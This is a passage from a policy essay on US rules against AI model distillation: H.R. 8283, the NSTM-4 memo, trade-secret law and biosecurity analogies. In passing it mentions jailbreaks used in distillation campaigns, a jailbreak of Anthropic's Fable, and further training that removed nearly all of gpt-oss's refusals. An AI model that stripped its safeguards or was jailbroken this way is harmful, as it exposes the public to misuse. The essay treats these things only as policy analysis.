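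That definition works well on the four collectors because it covers only the Chinese laboratory, whichever agreement the student had accepted. It would not cover a Chinese company that distilled an American model through an honestly registered account, but the provider can deal with that by closing the account. It's hard to see why the government should impose sanctions when the provider knew who its customer was all along.

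Maldonado also worries that the public list would rest on AI companies' disclosures, and proposes publishing a summary of the evidence behind each name. The September advisory shows why this would help. Outsiders could spot the impossible dates in its DeepSeek entry only because the agencies had published the list of teacher models.

Another proposal is to add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The bill already does not cover open models, and it describes authorised training as a legitimate research method. A safe harbour for research would still help the British student and the Norwegian testers, who benefit from neither point.

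The last objection is weaker. The Defense Department wants models free of usage policies that limit lawful military work, and Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. The department might be tempted to train around such refusals, but the bill applies only to foreigners, and Maldonado accepts that distilling a lawfully licensed model is "categorically different" from fraud. Explaining the government's own practice might be good diplomacy, but the bill can work without that explanation.

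For all these complaints, Maldonado wants an amended bill to pass.

### The case for sanctions

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that providers can't stop distillation alone, because Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from it and lose almost nothing when a provider closes their accounts. Losing access to American suppliers, banks and customers could do them serious harm.

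Its argument for making sanctions optional is that this leaves the President room to bargain. If the law required sanctions on every attacker, a laboratory that had already been caught would gain nothing by stopping. Because the bill uses "may", the President can delay sanctions, attach conditions to them or trade them for verifiable promises.

This is a good argument for discretion over sanctions, but the State Department must still publicly list any attacker the assessment identifies. Discretion also does little to reassure the British student, who would be relying on officials to ignore the broad wording of the law.

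The assessments may be the most useful part of the bill. Just Security accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory, and expects the reports to Congress to help fill that gap. The lack of such evidence was a serious problem in the debate over Kimi K3.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes distillation as a loophole in the export controls on AI chips, since China can distil American models "instead of training its own". This is overstated, because distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it. Moonshot still had to obtain enough chips to train Kimi K3.

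Past cases suggest that adding a company to the Entity List may not deter it from distillation. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation, and Anthropic accused both of distilling Claude in 2026. A listing for distillation might send a clearer message, but it would have much the same practical effects.

Tighter limits on computing seem to hurt more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Full blocking sanctions could have a similar effect if they led foreign data centres to stop renting chips to Chinese companies.

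Sanctions would also cause problems in the United States. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to listed laboratories. Together AI and similar businesses sell fine-tuning of Chinese open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, and it isn't clear whether they could continue if the President sanctioned either developer. IEEPA has an exemption for informational materials, but no court appears to have decided whether it covers a model's weights. Just Security recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

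Sanctions on named companies also can't easily stop abilities from spreading after they reach China. If Moonshot distils Claude and releases the weights of its own model, every other Chinese laboratory can download those weights without using an American account.

### The White House memo and the NIST bill

The day after the committee's vote, the White House issued NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios's memo on Chinese distillation campaigns. It distinguishes legitimate distillation from what it calls adversarial distillation, which it associates with coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government promised to warn American companies about the campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

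H.R. 8283 does not include measures to help companies coordinate. American developers already share some information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting this. A list of payment details used by fake accounts would help every provider, but a company lawyer worried about antitrust law may not want to send it to a competitor without official guidance.

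In October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models.

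| | H.R. 8283 | NSTM-4 | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Unauthorised extraction from closed American models | "Unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation" | Distillation attacks, as NIST would define them |
| Whom it targets | Any foreigner who carries out an attack | Foreign actors, mainly in China | Entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and others that NIST's director designates |
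| Consequences | Public list, Entity List vote, optional sanctions | A promise to explore measures | None, since the standards are voluntary |
| Legal status | Committee approval in April 2026 | In effect since 23 April 2026 | Proposed in October 2026 |

The memo focuses on scale, so it would not cover the British student, whom the House bill does not clearly exclude. But the memo's looser wording carries less risk, because a memo to government departments can't create a new offence.

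Harrigan and Whitesides proposed the NIST bill, which would ask technical experts to define a model extraction attack, six months after a House committee had unanimously approved sanctions for such attacks. Defining the attack before setting sanctions is the more sensible order. The two bills would overlap if both passed, because H.R. 8283 would also require Commerce to publish best practices against extraction.

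Harrigan argues for action on the grounds that China can stay six to 12 months behind the United States for 5% to 10% of the cost, wait for the American industry to falter, and then overtake it. The incentive to copy is real, but overtaking seems less likely, because a company that had saved money by copying would then need the researchers and computing power to go beyond the models it had copied.

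### Where the bill stands

According to the Congressional Budget Office, the committee's version would require Commerce to share information about threats with American model owners. The April text only required a channel for owners to inform Commerce.

In June Huizenga drafted another version as an amendment to a larger bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the April version's definition of an attack, which includes breach of terms, but moves the assessment, the public list and the power to designate countries from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce, which already runs the Entity List, would do most of the work, and the diplomats who deal with Beijing would have a smaller role.

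H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security had thought Congress might add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. The full House had passed its version of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but it isn't clear whether that version includes the distillation provisions.

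Politics may have slowed the bill. In April, an analyst quoted in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* thought President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing in May.

The US government doesn't appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation. The attackers list can't exist until the bill passes, NSTM-4 imposes no penalties, and the September advisory named six companies without restricting any of them. Hansen was still calling for Entity List action in November.

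### The June order on Anthropic's models

The US government used export controls on AI models in June 2026, but they restricted an American company's customers and were apparently not a response to distillation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a 12 June order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

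Anthropic described this as an order to suspend access and did not mention any requirement for export licences. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. It objected that the flaws found with the jailbreak were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

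The order applied regardless of purpose or permission. The British student and a foreign partner with Anthropic's written approval would both have lost access to Fable that evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. For a few weeks, the government had cut off foreign distillers' official access to Anthropic's best models, along with everyone else's, without defining distillation.

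## Whether rules based on intent or on method are coherent

A rule that leaves ordinary users alone, unlike the June order, has to pick out the bad cases by technique, purpose, permission, conduct or the finished model. To be coherent, it needs a trigger that is related to the harm that justifies the rule and that someone can observe before it's too late. It also has to address people who get the data or the model second-hand.

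### Three harms that people run together

People who object to distillation usually worry about one of three harms. The provider may lose customers to a cheaper model that it unwillingly helped to train. A rival state may gain an ability that helps its army or economy. Or a model that can do something dangerous, such as writing malware, may spread without safeguards.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* relies on all three, arguing that Chinese laboratories undercut the business that pays for American research, that their models reach the Chinese army, and that the abilities are copied without the original models' safety limits. One campaign could cause all three harms, but each can also occur without the others, as these invented cases show.

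| Case | Commercial loss | A rival state's gain | Unguarded capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US start-up distils Claude into a rival coding assistant with good safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic sells a Chinese company permission to distil Claude, at a price it is happy with | No | Yes | Only if the buyer leaves out the safeguards |
| A criminal gang trains an open-weight model on ChatGPT's answers about software flaws, for its own use | No | No | Yes |

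A ban on training competing models stops a start-up that would have sold a safe product for less money. It doesn't cover a criminal gang that trains a model, because the gang doesn't compete with OpenAI. OpenAI also forbids using its services for crime, but the gang would be breaking that rule even if it had never trained a model.

The evidence for the harms also varies. As evidence that a rival state benefits, Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, documenting dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The army evidently wants these models, but the contracts don't show how much of the models' ability came from distilling American ones. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason that Chinese developers keep up.

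Just Security refers to research suggesting that distillation can erode safety training, but gives no measurement for any Chinese model. Models can also lose their safeguards without distillation. OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero just by training it further, so even a perfectly enforced ban on distillation would leave this method available.

### Testing the five kinds of rule

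| Rule | Who can observe the trigger | Harm it fits best | People who get the data or model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method-based | The developer, during training | None of them | Covered only if they distil something themselves |
| Intent-based | Nobody directly, so officials have to infer it | Depends on which intent | Judged on their own intent |
| Permission-based | The provider, if it knows what the customer is training | Commercial loss | Usually not bound by the terms |
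| Conduct-based | The provider, while the queries arrive | Commercial loss | Missed, unless the rule mentions them |
| Outcome-based | Anyone able to test the finished model | Unguarded capability | Covered, because the model is the same in anyone's hands |

The best defence of a method-based rule is that nobody has to establish intent. A developer knows whether it trained on a teacher model's outputs, and an auditor with access to its files could check. The rule also treats Google and Moonshot alike. This makes the method a sensible trigger for a modest duty, such as naming the teacher. New York's abandoned distillation clause was similarly modest, since it would only have helped decide which developers needed a safety plan.

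A ban based on method makes little sense. A ban on distillation would stop Google from using it to make its own Gemini Flash models, but would not cover someone who stole Gemini's weights. Toner warns that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw attention away from hackers and dishonest employees. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about its AI chips, which no rule about distillation would have covered.

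Intent is harder to observe than method, but criminal courts routinely infer it from circumstances. An intent-based rule can also exempt an evaluator whose traffic looks just like a distiller's, which a rule based on traffic can't easily do.

It is hard to decide which intent should count. H.R. 8283 requires an intent to train a model, but a hospital and a weapons laboratory could both have that intent. An intent to compete suits a rule meant to prevent commercial loss. An intent to hurt people would suit a rule meant to prevent the danger from capabilities without safeguards, but many people who create that danger don't intend to hurt anyone. For example, a company that releases a distilled model without refusals may have forgotten to include them.

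Intent can also change after the data is collected. Suppose a university collects 100,000 of Claude's answers in March to measure how often Claude is wrong, and in June a new colleague uses them to train a model. Nobody had a forbidden purpose when the university queried Claude, and by June it is too late to prevent the queries. An intent-based rule can be coherent only if it specifies an intent that makes the harm more likely and when a person must have that intent.

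Under a permission-based rule, customers can read the terms in advance and the provider can charge for its consent, so no regulator has to estimate what the teacher model's answers are worth. This works well for commercial loss, because payment makes up for it. But permission doesn't change what the student model can do. If Anthropic sold a licence to a careless developer, the payment would compensate Anthropic, but everyone else would still be exposed to the risks of a model without safeguards.

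Conduct-based rules get closest to what people find offensive about the 2026 campaigns. A provider can see linked payments and false credentials on its own systems, and most people know without reading any terms that lying about who they are is wrong. Honest academics would mostly be safe, though testers who use assumed names would need an exemption, and the usual problem of false alarms would remain. The weakness is that a student model's usefulness to an army or a criminal doesn't depend on fraud. A patient company could get much the same model through one honest account, if the provider didn't object.

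Only an outcome-based rule tests for the dangerous ability itself. It would cover a model that learned to write malware without any teacher model, but not a distilled model that sorts letters. OpenAI applied such a test to gpt-oss before releasing it. However, a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then its weights may already be public. The rule also wouldn't help Anthropic against a rival that copied Claude's writing style and coding skill but nothing dangerous.

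None of the five triggers is a natural fit when the harm is a rival state gaining a capability. That harm depends on who receives the capability, so the obvious trigger is the recipient, as in export controls.

### Trade-secret law and improper means

Trade-secret law is a long-established rule about conduct. The federal statute, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor may learn the secret, but not by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The statute expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product works by studying it.

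A drinks company may analyse a rival's drink in its laboratory, but it may not bribe the rival's chemist for the recipe. If it did, it couldn't defend itself by proving that its laboratory would have found the recipe anyway. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, liability depends on the means the defendant actually used.

It is harder to say whether mass querying is more like the laboratory or the bribe. The best-known guidance comes from a life insurance case. Compulife sold access to a database of premiums, and anyone could get individual quotes from it free on public websites. Some competitors used a bot to collect these quotes in bulk. According to Winston & Strawn's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret*, the trial judge considered the database a trade secret but found that the competitors had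 not misappropriated it.

The Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision in 2020, reasoning that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". On this view, looking up quotes by hand is fine, but using a bot to collect an otherwise impossible number may not be. IPWatchdog's *‘Improper Means’* (2020) quotes the passage and calls the ruling very dubious. The court upheld the competitors' liability in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024). FisherBroyles (2024) puts the number of quotes taken at between 3 million and 43.5 million and notes that the judges compared the deception to secret photography from an aircraft.

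Judges have disagreed about mass automated copying, but the trade secret rulings lean against it. Fish & Richardson's *"Scraping" of a Publicly-Accessible Website Database May Be Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* mentions a 2003 Virginia ruling that also went against taking data with a software robot. No appeals court appears to have taken the opposite view of trade secrets. Reverse engineers have done better in copyright cases. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites two that video-game companies lost, and argues that distillation resembles what those courts allowed. But copyright doesn't protect how a product functions, so those cases are little guide to how courts would treat trade secrets.

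The court's point about robots doesn't apply well to AI. Compulife's quotes were on websites meant for people, whereas Anthropic sells API access for use by software. A person who asked one question a minute for eight hours would ask 480 in a day, and a customer's program can easily exceed that. If querying faster than a human could were improper, nearly every API customer would be misappropriating secrets.

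It's also unclear what the trade secret would be. Compulife's competitors reassembled much of its database, but distilling Claude doesn't reproduce its weights. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* questions whether outputs available to thousands of users can count as secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* quotes a broader theory that the secret is everything the model learned from its expensive training. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data might qualify. The most convincing candidate is probably Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic encrypts.

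Even if there is a secret, a distiller may claim to have reverse-engineered it. legallayer argues in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* that this defence belongs to people who own a product outright, not to API customers who accepted conditions and broke them. That seems partly right, since opening an account under a false name is misrepresentation. But the statute mentions breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", which is different from a promise not to build a competing model. OpenAI also tells customers that they own their outputs, which does not suggest a duty to keep them secret.

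A US start-up that distils a model under its own name would therefore have a reasonable defence to a trade-secret claim, though it could still lose on the contract. The defence may be weaker under European law. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* explains that the EU's trade secrets directive allows a contract to restrict reverse engineering.

American trade-secret law covers later recipients better than the other rules about conduct or permission do. It applies to someone who acquires a secret and knows, or has reason to know, that another person obtained it improperly. If Claude's hidden reasoning is a secret, a company that bought stolen traces from a data vendor could be liable even if it never queried Claude. H.R. 8283 might not cover that buyer. Trade-secret law also applies to foreigners abroad if somebody committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States,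 which might include sending fraudulent queries to American servers.

All of this remains untested. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes a lawsuit filed in February 2025 as an early test of whether extracting information from an AI system is lawful reverse engineering. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) still says courts could rule either way on prompts that violate a platform's terms. The New York Times asked the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler in June 2026 whether distillation was illegal, and she said it was not clear, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

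The comparison with trade-secret law fails completely for unguarded capability. The law protects an owner's advantage, whether the secret is a cake recipe or a way to attack a power station. If the owner publishes the secret, the protection ends, however dangerous the information is.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

US policy on dual-use biology instead starts from the danger that research poses. Until July 2026, it relied on a list of pathogens and toxins. The broader of two categories in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) covered research that met three conditions: it involved a listed pathogen or toxin, experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes (such as faster spread or resistance to drugs), and somebody could misapply the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Good motives did not exempt research,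 since the policy defined dual-use research as research "conducted for legitimate purposes".

The current version is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It drops the list and applies to any biological agent. It bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the work.

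The wording handles intent rather well. It covers a scientist who "seeks" to make a virus spread more easily, even before the experiment starts, as well as one who "achieves" this by accident and one who should have foreseen it. None of them has to intend harm. The relevant intent is to produce a particular biological result, and a reviewer can usually find it in the grant application, where scientists have to describe their experiments.

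Borderline projects go to an independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. If research unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not risky. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

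An AI version could require developers to predict, before training, whether a model might help a novice make a known pathogen, then test the model during training and stop if it proved more dangerous than predicted. This would partly solve the timing problem with outcome-based rules and would apply equally to distillation and reinforcement learning.

The drawback of such rules is that they are vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording will make things more confusing. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy's purpose is to chill all infectious disease research.

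Their worry has a precedent. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier order, and Huxiu reports that they remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

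AI developers might have even more trouble with a rule like this, because useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate. Copying a model that can reason about software weaknesses also copies its ability to find ways to attack, as a security executive quoted by Johnson points out, and defenders want that same ability.

The bigger difference is enforcement. The biology policy works because universities want federal grants, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. That incentive wouldn't work on Alibaba, which doesn't need an American grant to train Qwen. A published model may also be on thousands of computers by the next day, whereas a laboratory can destroy a dangerous virus that is still in its freezer.

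The government hasn't tried to extend its policy on high-risk life sciences research to AI models. The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials chose to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

The policy's separate category for international research would still be worth copying. It bars funding for work in a country of concern, however safe the experiment is. Danger and the involvement of rival states are assessed separately, so critics can argue about one without having to argue about the other.

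### A neutral technique and a double standard

Chen and Li report that China's Commerce Ministry defends distillation as a neutral technique and alleges a double standard. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes this case more fully. Its examples include Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, which American researchers trained on text from OpenAI's models. According to the article, only Chinese companies are accused of theft for doing this.

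Many Americans agree with part of this. Elon Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale". Johnson notes that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse American AI companies of building their models on other people's work, mostly without consent or payment.

Distillation is a neutral technique, and American officials accept this. Kratsios praised legitimate distillation in the same post that accused Moonshot. The technique's neutrality is a very good argument against a method-based ban, but it is no defence to a charge of fraud, just as the neutrality of photocopying doesn't excuse entering an office with a fake pass.

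The complaint about training data is stronger. The Fudan article says that authors sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies proceed. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Just Security also concedes that American laboratories often scraped websites in ways that may have violated the sites' terms.

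A company that treated other people's terms as optional is in a weak position to argue that breaking its own is a serious wrong. The double-standard charge therefore holds, at least as a matter of fairness, against a permission-based rule that protects providers from commercial loss.

Just Security replies that the campaigns involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion, and that people can sue American laboratories in American courts. This is a good reply, and the judge in the Anthropic case drew a similar distinction between training on books and how the company obtained them. But the distinction has to apply to everyone. Downloading millions of pirated books would fail a test of improper means as clearly as opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the main difference is that Anthropic has had to pay for the downloads.

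The Fudan article cites Cursor, a coding tool, as an example of an American company distilling a Chinese model. Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026, and developers then discovered that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. About a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 had gone into that base model.

Cursor should have named the base model at launch, but it had further trained weights that Moonshot had published, which isn't distillation. Chen and Li add that nearly 200 US start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, which is decent evidence that American companies depend on them. To prove a double standard about fraud, though, the ministry would need to name an American company that used false accounts to get around a Chinese provider's limits.

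Charges of hypocrisy matter much less when the harm is that a rival state benefits, since governments are expected to favor their own armies. Just Security says its case for sanctions rests on national security, not on the innocence of American companies. But on that argument the fraud doesn't matter much either, since the Chinese army would benefit just as much from capabilities that Moonshot had bought openly. Officials who make this argument would be clearer if they dropped the word "theft" and said that they want export controls on AI models, which is in effect what they are arguing for.

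The danger of a model without safeguards does not depend on its developer's conduct. A model that helps a novice write malware is dangerous even if its developer has never broken a contract. One version of the double-standard charge is valid here, though. If the United States restricts Chinese open-weight models because they lack safeguards, it should hold American ones to the same test.
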